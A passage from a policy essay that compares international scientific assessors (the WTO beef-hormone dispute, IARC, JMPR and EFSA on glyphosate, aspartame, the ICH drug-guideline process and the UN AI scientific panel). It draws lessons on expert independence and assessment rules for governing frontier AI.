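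The principle that assessors should not judge challenges to their own work adds a requirement to the five tests of independence, because a scientist could pass all five when making an assessment and still be the wrong person to hear an appeal against it. The EC had also objected that Boobis received research funding from the pharmaceutical industry. The judges dismissed this objection because the EC had offered no evidence linking those companies to makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones. They did find a problem with his role in the assessment being challenged.

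The panel had written its own procedure for choosing experts and let both sides comment on the candidates. The trade law scholar Pauwelyn (2009) cites the selection as an example of informal norms emerging inside the WTO's system of hard law. The EC had objected repeatedly to the two men, so consultation alone did not fix the problem. An AI body would do better to adopt a rule on conflicts of this kind before its first challenge.

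The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the 2003 ban but did not decide whether the ban was lawful, and the tariffs could continue. The ban is still in force, but the two sides settled part of the dispute in 2009, when the EU agreed to admit more high-quality beef from untreated cattle and the United States agreed to scale back its tariffs.

### A check on protectionism, or on caution

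Supporters of the SPS rules see them as a way to expose protectionism. A government that wants to protect its farmers can nearly always describe an import ban as a health measure, and foreigners have little chance of proving otherwise. Asking for a risk assessment avoids arguments about motive. On this view, the rules worked as intended in the hormone case, because in 1998 the EC could not produce an assessment that supported its ban, despite having had years to do one.

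Critics answer that the rules also restrict governments that simply want to be more cautious than the international assessor. The EC applied its ban to its own farmers, and the Appellate Body overturned the panel's finding that the ban was discriminatory or a disguised restriction on trade. The European Commission welcomed the 1998 outcome partly because the judges had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions. But the third, that the ban lacked a supporting assessment, was enough to defeat it. The EC said it wanted to avoid any unnecessary exposure to hormones that might damage DNA. A public can reasonably want that when a drug mainly benefits producers.

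The 2008 ruling gave such governments more room. According to a WTO news item (2008), the EC read it to mean that panels should check whether an assessment has coherent reasoning and respectable evidence behind it, not decide which science is best. The judges also accepted that a country seeking more protection may need different research than the international standard relied on, though its goal must not determine the findings. *Independence of Experts and Standards for Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (2017), a legal article on these rules, adds that the level of protection a country wants can affect whether the existing evidence counts as insufficient.

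The critics seem to have the better argument on the 1998 facts, because the ban failed even though the judges did not find it protectionist. The later version of the rule is easier to defend, since a cautious government needs respectable science but does not have to win a scientific debate. But 17 studies are expensive for a poor country, and borrowing an assessment helps only if somebody else has done one that supports the country's measure.

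### Where rules on AI would fall

The SPS Agreement would probably not cover AI models, because its definitions are limited to risks from food, pests and certain diseases. A lawyer might argue that it covers a rule against models that help people create crop diseases, but this would stretch the text a long way. Another WTO agreement, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), is more likely to apply. It covers mandatory rules about products, voluntary standards, and the tests that governments use to check compliance, but not SPS measures.

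The TBT Agreement also requires governments to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. If a rule follows an international standard for such an aim, panels presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But the agreement does not require every stricter rule to rest on a risk assessment, as Article 5.1 does. Governments should weigh the risks and the available scientific information, and their rules should not restrict trade more than necessary. An international assessor therefore has less influence, because a cautious government has more freedom to set stricter rules.

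The treaty does not name a body like Codex whose standards automatically count. In 2000 the WTO's TBT committee adopted six principles for developing international standards instead:

- transparency;
- openness to all WTO members;
- impartiality and consensus;
- effectiveness and relevance;
- coherence with the work of other bodies;
- attention to the needs of developing countries.

The Appellate Body relied on these principles in 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It ruled that an organisation which new countries could join only by invitation was not open enough to produce an international standard. A small club of governments with advanced AI industries might not qualify for the same reason, even if its scientists were excellent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, whose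 joint committee writes AI standards, would meet the openness requirement much more easily.

Whether a standard needs consensus is less settled. In 2002, in a dispute over which fish could be sold as sardines, the Appellate Body held that a standard could count under the TBT Agreement even without consensus. Governments also disagree about which organisations qualify. The United States has long argued that private standards bodies can qualify if they follow the principles, while the EU has tended to favour ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. Most of the principles concern how a body writes its standards, so they would not stop a committee from adopting a threshold for dangerous AI capabilities that no independent scientist had assessed.

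It is also unclear whether the TBT Agreement would apply to most frontier AI. It covers goods, so a rule about the AI in a car or a medical device fits fairly easily. But many customers use a frontier model over the internet, on computers in another country, which looks more like a service. Services come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which gives international standards much less legal weight. Many GATS obligations also apply only in sectors that a government has chosen to open.

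Lawyers disagree most about the cases in between. WTO members have never settled whether software that customers download is a good or a service, and a model that anyone can download raises the same question. It is also debatable whether a rule about a developer's conduct, such as a requirement to keep a safety team or report incidents, is a rule about a product. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT committee in 2021, so it evidently thought that at least part of the law might fall under the TBT Agreement. Some measures could fall under both treaties. A government might defend others as necessary for its essential security, since both the goods and services rules have exceptions for that.

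Governments could avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a new agreement that names an AI assessor or standards body, as the SPS Agreement names Codex. That would give the body's findings more force, but it would also give governments and developers with money at stake a stronger reason to try to influence those findings.

### Appeals without judges

All of these treaties have become harder to enforce. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges, complaining that the tribunal exceeded its powers. Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the empty tribunal. The panel's ruling is then not binding, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

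The EU, China, Japan, Canada, Britain and several other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Many leading frontier developers are American, so a dispute over whether a country could keep out one of their models might never get a final ruling. Members still use the SPS and TBT committees to question each other's rules before a dispute starts. But a government that ignored an international AI assessment would risk much less at the WTO today than the EC did in 1998.

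## Glyphosate: two assessments under the World Health Organization

The WHO runs IARC, the cancer agency whose work the EC cited in the hormone dispute, and helps run JMPR, which assesses pesticide residues for Codex. In 2015 and 2016, the two published seemingly contradictory findings on the weedkiller glyphosate.

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, which Monsanto developed and Bayer now sells. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

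### How IARC classifies a substance

IARC sorts substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is for those that do, Group 2A for those that probably do and Group 2B for those that possibly do. Group 3 is for substances with too little evidence to classify. The groups do not reflect how much cancer a substance causes. Processed meat is in Group 1 along with tobacco, although smoking kills far more people. Under IARC's rules, which Bayer quotes in its defence of glyphosate, experts should identify hazards "even when risks are very low at current exposure levels", because new uses could raise exposure.

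According to Guyton (2018), an IARC scientist, the agency announced its glyphosate meeting a year ahead and called for data and experts. In January 2015 it published the participants' names and interests so that outsiders could object. In March, 17 experts from 11 countries met in Lyon for eight days to classify glyphosate and four other pesticides (Guyton 2018). They considered about 1,000 publications on glyphosate and cited 269 (IARC 2015).

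The experts graded three kinds of evidence separately. They called the evidence in people "limited". Some studies of farm workers had found more non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, among those who used glyphosate. They called the evidence in animals "sufficient" because mice that received pure glyphosate had developed tumours. They also found "strong" evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic, meaning it damages DNA. Under IARC's rules, limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals normally put a substance in Group 2A.

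### Residues in food

The WHO planned JMPR's 2016 meeting because of IARC's finding. According to the WHO's Q&A *Food safety* (2016), IARC identifies hazards, which is the first step of a risk assessment, and JMPR then estimates the risk from food. JMPR gave most weight to studies in which mammals swallowed the chemical, and less to studies of distantly related species, such as caimans, and of other routes of exposure.

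JMPR concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer in rats, but could not rule out that it does in mice at very high doses. It kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 1 mg per kg of body weight.

The two findings are compatible, because a chemical can give mice tumours at very high doses and still be safe in the traces people eat in bread. JMPR's conclusion also doesn't cover a farm worker soaked by a leaking spray tank. The WHO called the two bodies' work "different, yet complementary", which is fair in JMPR's case.

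It does not account for the finding of the European Union's food safety assessor, EFSA. In November 2015, EFSA concluded in *Glyphosate* that the chemical was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". EFSA was answering much the same question as IARC and gave the opposite answer.

### Published studies and company files

IARC uses only publicly available evidence so that other scientists can check its conclusions. EFSA and JMPR also read unpublished company reports. When JMPR experts compared the files, they found 30 unpublished company studies cited in the European assessment that neither IARC in 2015 nor JMPR in its 2004 review had evaluated. IARC also set aside some company studies of cancer in animals because only summary tables were public, and these gave too little detail to assess independently.

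The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which agreed with EFSA, argued in 2019 that its own evaluation was "more robust" than IARC's because it also included unpublished work. The public could not examine much of that unpublished work.

IARC's rule has a drawback too. The Agricultural Health Study, the largest study of farmers, followed more than 50,000 farmers and pesticide applicators in two American states and found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC's experts thought the follow-up was too short for this result to outweigh the other studies. Longer follow-up data already existed, but the researchers had not yet published them, so IARC could not consider them under its rule.

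In *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, Kabat (2019) criticises IARC's process, drawing partly on reporting by Kate Kelland of Reuters. In 2017 Kelland reported that Aaron Blair, who chaired the IARC meeting and had worked on the farmers' study, knew that the newer data showed no link. Blair testified in a lawsuit that those data would have changed IARC's analysis. IARC replied that its rules exclude unpublished data, whatever they show.

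The update came out in 2018, after a three-year delay that affected whether the human evidence looked statistically significant. In *Glyphosate*, the EPA's reply to public comments, Perron (2020) gives the agency's pooled estimates from studies of people. Before the update, exposed people had an estimated 1.27 times the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of unexposed people (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.59). With the update, the estimate fell to 1.14 (0.87 to 1.50). The first interval just excludes no effect and the second includes it, although the second is also compatible with a considerable increase.

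The European Union has since reduced the conflict between the two approaches. Under rules that took effect in March 2021, companies must notify EFSA of safety studies when they commission them, and EFSA publishes the studies they submit, apart from some confidential details. Regulators can still use company data, but outsiders can now read it, and EFSA has a record of a study even if the company drops it. A similar register would be useful for AI evaluations, since a developer can easily run a test many times and report only some of the results.

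### Benbrook's count

The split was especially wide on genotoxicity. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the tests that each agency used. IARC's main tables had 118, of which 83 (70 percent) were positive. The EPA cited 51 of them but gave little weight to 24 that used commercial weedkillers instead of pure glyphosate, which left 27 central to its evaluation. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests that companies had commissioned to get their products approved.

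The table groups Benbrook's figures by type of test, covering every test in the two agencies' main tables.

| Type of test | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 51 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Micronuclei (a sign of chromosome damage) in live mammals | 29 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Direct DNA damage | 2 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 27 | 19 |
| Total | 95 | 1 (1%) | 122 | 89 (73%) |

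Part of the gap comes from what each side chose to test. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, and glyphosate nearly always passes that test, whoever runs it. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Several companies sell glyphosate and each had to submit its own file, but Benbrook notes that they ran dozens more of these tests after meeting the requirements. The published tests mostly measured direct DNA damage, which companies rarely examined.

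But companies and published studies both often looked for micronuclei in live mammals, and the gap remains in those tests. Of the 29 company tests, 1 was positive, compared with 10 of the 20 published ones. Reviews of drug trials have also found that industry-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor's product.

Bias is only one possible reason. Journals may prefer positive results, and scientists may not bother to write up negative ones. Benbrook notes that about 27 percent of the published tests were negative, but concedes that nobody knows how many others went unpublished. Company scientists also sometimes class a test as negative when an effect appears only at a dose that poisons the cells. This can be good practice or a convenient excuse.

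Benbrook counted a test as positive if it showed a significant effect at any dose. A test with four doses, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, has a 19 percent chance of producing at least one. False positives would therefore inflate the published figure somewhat, but 19 percent is far below 73 percent. A more basic objection is that counting tests gives careful and poor ones equal weight.

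Perron reports that the EPA went through Benbrook's tables and found one study that it needed to re-examine, which did not change the agency's conclusions. The agency objected that many of the newer independent studies used commercial products without measuring the glyphosate or identifying the other ingredients, so nobody could attribute the effects to glyphosate itself. Benbrook answers that people are exposed to the commercial products, which are often more toxic than pure glyphosate. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that regulators should require long-term tests of the products as sold.

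Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which prepared the European Union's assessment, also rejects the idea that company studies explain the split, listing it among "popular misconceptions" (BfR, 2016). Benbrook also has an interest, having served since 2016 as an expert witness for people suing over Roundup. He declared this in the paper, said the lawyers had no role in it, and thanked ten reviewers, far more than most papers get. Readers can recount the tests from his tables, and the difference is too large to depend on a few doubtful classifications.

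### Conflicts of interest on both sides

JMPR's critics focused on the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit that brings together scientists from companies, universities and governments and gets much of its money from industry. The Guardian reported that ILSI had received about $1 million in 2012 from Monsanto and a trade association for pesticide makers. The day after JMPR published its conclusion, Greenpeace's *Industry ties raise questions about UN body assessing glyphosate cancer risk* (2016) objected to at least two experts' industry ties. Alan Boobis, whose work for JECFA had caused trouble in the hormone case, co-chaired JMPR and was vice-president of ILSI's European branch. Angelo Moretto, the rapporteur, held a position in another part of ILSI.

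The WHO replied that such roles were unpaid and reflected the experts' scientific standing, and that none of them led ILSI. The WHO excludes people who have consulted for industry on a chemical on the agenda or personally received industry research grants related to it. It also does not put experts in charge of a chemical at JMPR if they have handled it for a national regulator. The WHO found no conflicts of interest in the 2016 group.

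No one has shown that ILSI affected the glyphosate result. But the WHO's rule mainly covers ties to the particular chemical, and according to the WHO, some of the experts had worked in ILSI groups that develop methods for assessing chemical risks. If industry influenced those methods, it would affect every assessment that used them, and no single declaration would reveal it. The WHO also keeps the declarations confidential. It publishes its experts' names and biographies for comment, whereas IARC also announced its experts' interests.

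The complaint against IARC concerned Christopher Portier, an American statistician who advised the 2015 meeting. He attended as an "invited specialist", a category for people with useful knowledge and a possible conflict of interest. Invited specialists may answer questions but may not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the classification. Portier's conflict was his part-time work for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Later in March 2015, shortly after IARC announced its result, he agreed to advise a law firm that went on to sue Monsanto. He acknowledged this agreement in testimony in 2017.

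Portier said the payments had not influenced his views. IARC said he had played no part in the classification. That addresses concerns about the vote, but an adviser can still influence the people who vote. Because he took on the glyphosate work after the meeting, a form completed beforehand could not have listed it. Only a limit on later work, such as a two-year ban on paid testimony about the substance, would deal with such cases. Such a ban would be a real sacrifice for an expert, because tens of thousands of people eventually brought claims over Roundup and both sides needed witnesses.

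### Later reviews and a retraction

Regulators have mostly kept their original conclusion. In 2023 EFSA reviewed glyphosate again and found no critical areas of concern. The member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval, and the European Commission renewed it for ten years.

In a 2020 interim decision, the US EPA found that glyphosate posed no risks of concern to human health. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out the part on human health, because the EPA's evidence did not properly support its cancer conclusion and the agency had not followed its own guidelines. The EPA then withdrew the whole interim decision (EPA 2022). The judges checked the EPA's reasoning, much as WTO panels are supposed to do, and did not find that glyphosate causes cancer.

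In late 2025, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted one of the best-known papers in the debate, a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that concluded Roundup posed no health risk to people. Company documents released in a lawsuit had revealed that Monsanto employees wrote the article without appearing as authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The named authors may also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto, according to the retraction notice, parts of which Nestle (2026) reproduces. The editor also objected that the review based its conclusions solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies available at the time, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto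 ghostwriting, other ethics problems*.

The journal retracted the paper eight years after the documents became public. According to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, it did so after a formal request from Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral student in New Zealand who had studied the paper's influence. Some toxicologists still defend the paper, and *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) called for the journal to reverse its decision.

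The article was a review, so its retraction removes no experiments from regulators' files. The EPA says it has considered more than 6,000 studies and will not rely on this one in its next assessment, which it planned to release for comment in 2026, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). The episode does more to weaken the idea that published research is safe from company influence, because the article passed peer review and readers had no way to tell for 17 years who had written it. IARC's rule lets outsiders examine the evidence but can't guarantee that they know who produced it.

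### How much the assessor mattered

IARC and JMPR seem to have reached different conclusions mostly because they asked different questions. IARC asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer under any conditions, while JMPR asked about residues in food. JMPR's caveat about mice is compatible with IARC's answer. Benbrook, who had strong reasons to defend the 2A classification, thinks IARC would probably not have reached it under the limits that the EPA and EFSA placed on their assessments. This is a guess, but it deserves more weight because it goes against his own side.

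The distinction between hazard and risk explains little of the disagreement between IARC and EFSA, since both made a finding about hazard. EFSA assessed pure glyphosate, while IARC also considered commercial products, but this accounts for only part of the gap, because IARC's experts found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong evidence of genotoxicity for pure glyphosate too. The rest comes from the choice of assessor, since the two bodies had different rules about admissible evidence and different habits in weighing it. For instance, IARC looked for upward trends in tumours across the dose groups and treated rare tumours as important, while European reviewers gave more weight to direct comparisons with untreated animals and to whether tumours appeared only at extreme doses.

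Nobody can say how much the individual experts mattered, because no two groups have assessed the same file under the same instructions. That experiment would be fairly cheap compared with the litigation. Without it, the charges about ILSI and Portier point to risks of bias but don't show that other people would have reached different conclusions. The evidence that the rules mattered is much stronger. An assessor who read only the company tests in Benbrook's table would find almost no sign of DNA damage, while one who read only the published tests would find it in nearly three quarters of them.

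This suggests that whoever sets up an assessor for frontier AI should put at least as much effort into its terms of reference as into its membership. The terms would have to specify, for example, whether the assessor is judging what a skilled attacker could do with a model that has no safeguards, or what ordinary users are likely to do with the released version. Otherwise, two honest panels could reach opposite headline findings about the same model.

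### Aspartame: the same split with an explanation attached

The WHO handled its next prominent case, aspartame, a sweetener common in diet drinks, differently. In 2023 IARC and JECFA coordinated their reviews, met within a few weeks of each other and released their results together on 14 July.

IARC put aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", because of limited evidence linking it to liver cancer. JECFA found no convincing reason to change the acceptable daily intake of up to 40 mg per kg of body weight, or 2,800 mg for a 70 kg adult. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, that person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. The WHO included this calculation in its announcement and explained how the two findings fit together.

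In the glyphosate case, the two findings came 14 months apart, and in the meantime campaigners and companies offered their own interpretations. Releasing the aspartame results together gave readers the classification and the safe intake at once. The two bodies still judged the evidence separately, so neither had to soften its conclusion to suit the other. But Reuters had reported IARC's classification two weeks early, so many people read that their diet drink might cause cancer before they saw any figure for a safe intake.

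## Drug rules written by regulators and companies together: the ICH

Food and pesticide assessors depend on studies that companies run, so it matters who decides which studies a company must produce. For new medicines, regulators and drug companies decide this together in the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH). Companies are entitled to seats in the ICH, whereas JECFA and JMPR keep them off their committees.

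Regulators and research-based manufacturers from the United States, the European Union and Japan founded the ICH in April 1990. At the time, each market had its own testing rules. A company had to run several stability studies, for example, to show different authorities how long a pill keeps on the shelf. By mid-2021 the ICH had produced 67 guidelines, according to its thirtieth-anniversary publication (ICH, 2021). They cover manufacturing quality, animal safety tests, clinical trials and topics that span these areas, such as file formats.

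The ICH writes guidelines for drug testing but does not approve drugs itself. If a company develops a new painkiller, the guidelines set out how long to dose animals with it, how to run the trials in patients and how to arrange the results in an application. The company sends the application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and other authorities. Each has its own staff review the evidence, and they can reach different conclusions. But companies do take part in deciding how many months of animal testing are enough, which is also a judgement about risk.

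### Members, money and votes

The ICH's founding regulators are the FDA, the European Commission and Japan's health ministry with its drug agency. Its founding trade associations are PhRMA from the United States, EFPIA from Europe and JPMA from Japan. Three more associations representing makers of biotech drugs, generics and over-the-counter medicines have since joined. Regulators now far outnumber the trade associations. The ICH had 25 members and 41 observers in November 2025, according to RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025). A year later Hong Kong became the 20th regulatory member, as its government announced in *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026).

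Makers of new drugs were once the ICH's main source of money, according to Pink Sheet's *ICH seeks independence from innovator industry funds, more members and legal status*. In 2015 the members turned the ICH into a Swiss non-profit association that charges every member fees. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016) lists among the aims of this change less dependence on industry funding and a clearer separation between the regulators' role in decisions and the companies'. Lindström-Gommers chaired the ICH Assembly, where all the members meet.

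*ICH Transparency* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the ICH's 2017 budget was about $1.7 million, and that founding members paid about $238,000 and ordinary members about $20,000. If each founder paid $238,000, the three founding trade associations supplied about $714,000, or 42 percent of the budget. That is a large share for an organisation trying to reduce its dependence on industry, but the sum is small, and members also pay for their own delegates to attend meetings.

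The Assembly tries to decide by consensus. If it can't reach one, it can vote, but only regulators may vote on which topics to take up and which guidelines to adopt. Regulators gained the final say over guidelines in 2012, before the wider reform. PhRMA's representative called the shift in power "appropriate" and said the public had to be able to trust the ICH, according to Pink Sheet's *ICH Reforms Will "Professionalize" Harmonization, PhRMA's Rep Says*.

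As of 2021, the Assembly had agreed on every new topic by consensus, so regulators had never had to outvote the companies to start work on one. Perhaps companies rarely object, or perhaps regulators avoid proposing topics that companies would resist. The voting record can't show which explanation is right.

### From a proposal to a guideline

Any member or observer can propose a topic. A Management Committee screens the proposals once a year and recommends some to the Assembly. If the Assembly agrees, a small group writes a paper defining the problem, along with a plan setting out the costs and benefits of a common rule.

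An expert working group then drafts the guideline. Regulators and trade associations appoint their own experts to these groups. The rapporteur, who leads the scientific discussion, can come from either side, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, part of a training course for patients. Since the 2015 reform, each group has also had a regulatory chair, who makes sure the group follows the agreed procedure and timetable.

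The table follows the latest revision of the guideline on good clinical practice, known as E6(R3), through the formal steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | E6(R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The working group agrees on a technical document | Experts from regulators and industry | Work began in November 2019 |
| 2a | ICH members agree on the document | Regulators and industry | Before May 2023 |
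| 2b | Members adopt it as a draft guideline for consultation | Regulators only | Consultation opened on 19 May 2023 |
| 3 | Regulators collect comments and the working group revises the draft | Regulators, after discussion with industry experts | 2023 to 2025 |
| 4 | Members adopt the final guideline | Regulators only | 6 January 2025 |
| 5 | Each authority puts it into effect | Each regulator | 23 July 2025 in the EU |

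Companies lose their formal say after Step 2a. McBride explains in *International Harmonization via ICH, WHO, and Other Global Initiatives* that the companies' experts stay in the working group at Step 3 and can still argue for changes, but the revised draft goes forward with the regulators' signatures. Regulators can refuse to adopt it, but by then the companies' experts may have spent years shaping the text.

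Good clinical practice is the set of rules for running trials on people, including the duties of the company and the doctors, the work of ethics boards, and record-keeping. The ICH adopted its first version in 1996. According to the law firm Plesner's *New version of ICH GCP Guideline E6(R3) on Good Clinical Practice*, the ICH proposed an overhaul in 2017, partly because trials were using new kinds of data and technology, and its Assembly endorsed the revision in June 2019. An FDA official served as rapporteur and an EMA official as regulatory chair.

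University researchers also run trials, but they have no seat at the ICH. For this revision, the ICH consulted much more widely than its formal steps require. It brought in six academic experts to work with the group and published draft principles in April 2021, two years before the formal consultation. Two webinars the next month drew more than 5,500 participants.

The process was also slow. The ICH had planned to open the consultation in 2022 and finish in about three to three and a half years, but the work took just over five. Codex reported an average of 4.2 years for its own work. The second annex, on trials that use methods such as home visits or routine health data, took even longer. It takes effect in the EU in January 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Agnès Saint Raymond, an EMA official, conceded in the anniversary publication that the ICH's long timelines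 do not suit public health emergencies.

### What both sides gain

Companies know which tests are practical and useful because they run them. Regulators see applications from many competing companies, including applications that fail. A working group can draw on both kinds of knowledge while it is still writing the rule, when mistakes are easy to correct.

Common rules also reduce repeated work, because a company can use one set of studies, arranged in one format, to apply to several authorities. The ICH also developed a standard format for reporting side effects, and in 2020 the European Union alone processed more than 1.8 million reports. When reports from different countries use the same format and medical terms, regulators can more easily spot reactions too rare to be noticed in any single country.

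The rules have spread well beyond the founders. A regulator must implement three core guidelines, including the one on good clinical practice, before it can join, and then commit to a timetable for others. Membership also brought prestige, because the WHO for a time linked it to the label "stringent regulatory authority", though the WHO proposed to change this as the ICH expanded, according to Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*.

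It is less certain how much this has helped patients. Thomas Cueni, then head of IFPMA, the drug industry's global federation, wrote in the ICH's anniversary publication that common guidelines had saved time and given people greater access to new medicines. That is plausible, but he represented the companies that benefit, and he didn't estimate the size of the effect. Another contributor to the publication urged the ICH to pay for academic research into the effects of its guidelines, so that decisions would depend less on expert opinion and more on evidence.

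### Large companies and the agenda

Trade associations can hold five of the 14 memberships on the Management Committee, which screens new topics before the Assembly sees them. Employees of large companies often fill these seats. IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* names delegates from Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly. IFPMA, an observer without a vote, had over 40 experts and alternates in more than 20 groups (IFPMA, 2024). The representational capture that Berman describes could easily arise in these groups, long before anyone votes.

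In May 2021 the ICH had 759 experts in 34 working groups, and 58 percent of them came from the three founding trade associations and the regulators of the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. This figure combines regulators and companies, so it measures the dominance of rich countries better than the dominance of industry.

The ICH has responded to some of these concerns by becoming more open. It began publishing its steering committee's agendas and its groups' work plans in 2013, and the membership of its working groups in 2017. Outsiders can now see who helped write a guideline, which would have been difficult for most of the ICH's history.

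### Shorter and fewer tests

Several guidelines reduced the testing that companies must do. The ICH cut long-term toxicity studies in animals other than rodents from 12 months to nine. For cancer testing, it let companies replace a two-year study in at least 500 ordinary mice with a six-month study in less than half as many genetically modified mice. A later revision, which had reached consultation by 2021, lets companies skip the two-year rat study for some drugs if other data make the cancer risk clear enough. A PhRMA representative was at one time rapporteur for that revision.

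Reducing animal testing was an aim of the ICH from the start, and some of the old tests had little value. Before proposing to drop the rat study for some drugs, the ICH spent eight to nine years checking how well researchers could predict the study's results from other evidence, which is a good way to relax a safety rule. But shorter studies and fewer animals also save companies money, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether science, animal welfare or cost mattered most.

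The guidelines can also discourage regulators from asking companies for more. The ICH hired a research centre to survey how well regulators apply its guidelines, and about 30 companies took part in each round. Under the survey's definitions, a regulator that changes a guideline has implemented it adequately only if the change is justified and does not increase the regulatory burden. The 2021 round was mainly meant to help determine which regulators could stand for election to the Management Committee, so companies were supplying evidence on whether their own regulators were eligible.

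Such a rule makes sense because a common standard achieves little if every country adds its own tests. But it also means the guideline sets the most a country may require, as well as the least. In the hormone case, the WTO's appeal judges treated a country's choice of a higher level of protection as a right. An AI standards body that copied the ICH should let governments require extra tests without losing their standing.

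### Patients and poorer countries

No patient group is a member of the ICH. According to Fernand Sauer, a former head of the EMA, the founding regulators thought the WHO could best represent patients, but the WHO is an observer and cannot vote. International patient groups may now apply to become observers too.

One contributor to the anniversary publication argued that involving patients directly would be difficult because the guidelines are very technical and no group of patients could represent the whole world. The first objection is weaker than the second, since patients already sit as full members on the EMA's drug safety committee, which also deals with technical material. The ICH has responded mainly by consulting patients more. In November 2025 it also published a draft guideline on studies of what patients prefer, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for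 Harmonisation*. This may give companies better evidence about patients' wishes, but it doesn't give patients a say over the guideline itself.

Poorer countries face practical barriers to joining. A regulator must first have attended at least three meetings in two years and appointed experts to working groups, at its own expense. Hong Kong became a member in three years instead of the eight to ten its government had expected, but few poor countries could put as much effort into it. No African regulator was a member in 2021. Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025, but they must now implement many guidelines written before they had a vote.

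### The last word and the separate reviewer

The arrangement works, as far as it does, partly because regulators have the last word. Companies can contribute knowledge and argue for lighter rules, but they cannot adopt a guideline or block one by vote. The FDA notes that guidelines take several years and need the approval of many authorities and associations, and that long delays by one country can damage trust. A regulator that objects at the last moment therefore risks losing the others' trust, but it can still object. ISO, which also writes standards by consensus, does not reserve a final vote for regulators.

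The second feature is that regulators decide whether each drug passes, even though companies helped write the rules. If an ICH guideline turns out to be too lenient, an FDA reviewer who sees a worrying result in the painkiller's data can still ask for another study or recommend against approval. However, the reviewer may not notice a harm that the required tests were never designed to detect.

Frontier developers could reasonably help write the methods for testing AI models, since they know the models best. To match the ICH, governments would have to control the final text and employ people who can examine each model's test results and stop its release. The second requirement is harder to meet, because the ICH could rely on drug agencies that already had the staff and the legal power to refuse a product.

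## The UN scientific panel on AI and the proposals for an international assessor

Two international groups assess the risks of AI by reviewing other people's research. One is a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025, and the other writes the *International AI Safety Report*. No international body can examine a frontier AI model and stop its release, as a national drug agency can with a medicine. Governments, researchers and some developers have proposed going further than these reviews.

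### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*. Governments had agreed on the idea a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers.

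An open call for panel members in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its cultural agency (UNESCO) and its digital office reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

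Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General was to look for outstanding expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, while giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Chinese and American companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but only four of the 40 members come from those two countries.

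Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. They have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it sets no rule for when a member must sit out a discussion.

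Such a rule would be harder to write than the one for JECFA, the food additives committee, whose members can sit out the discussion of a single substance. Some of the UN panel's members come from the private sector, and a member who worked for an AI developer would have an interest in most of what the panel discusses.

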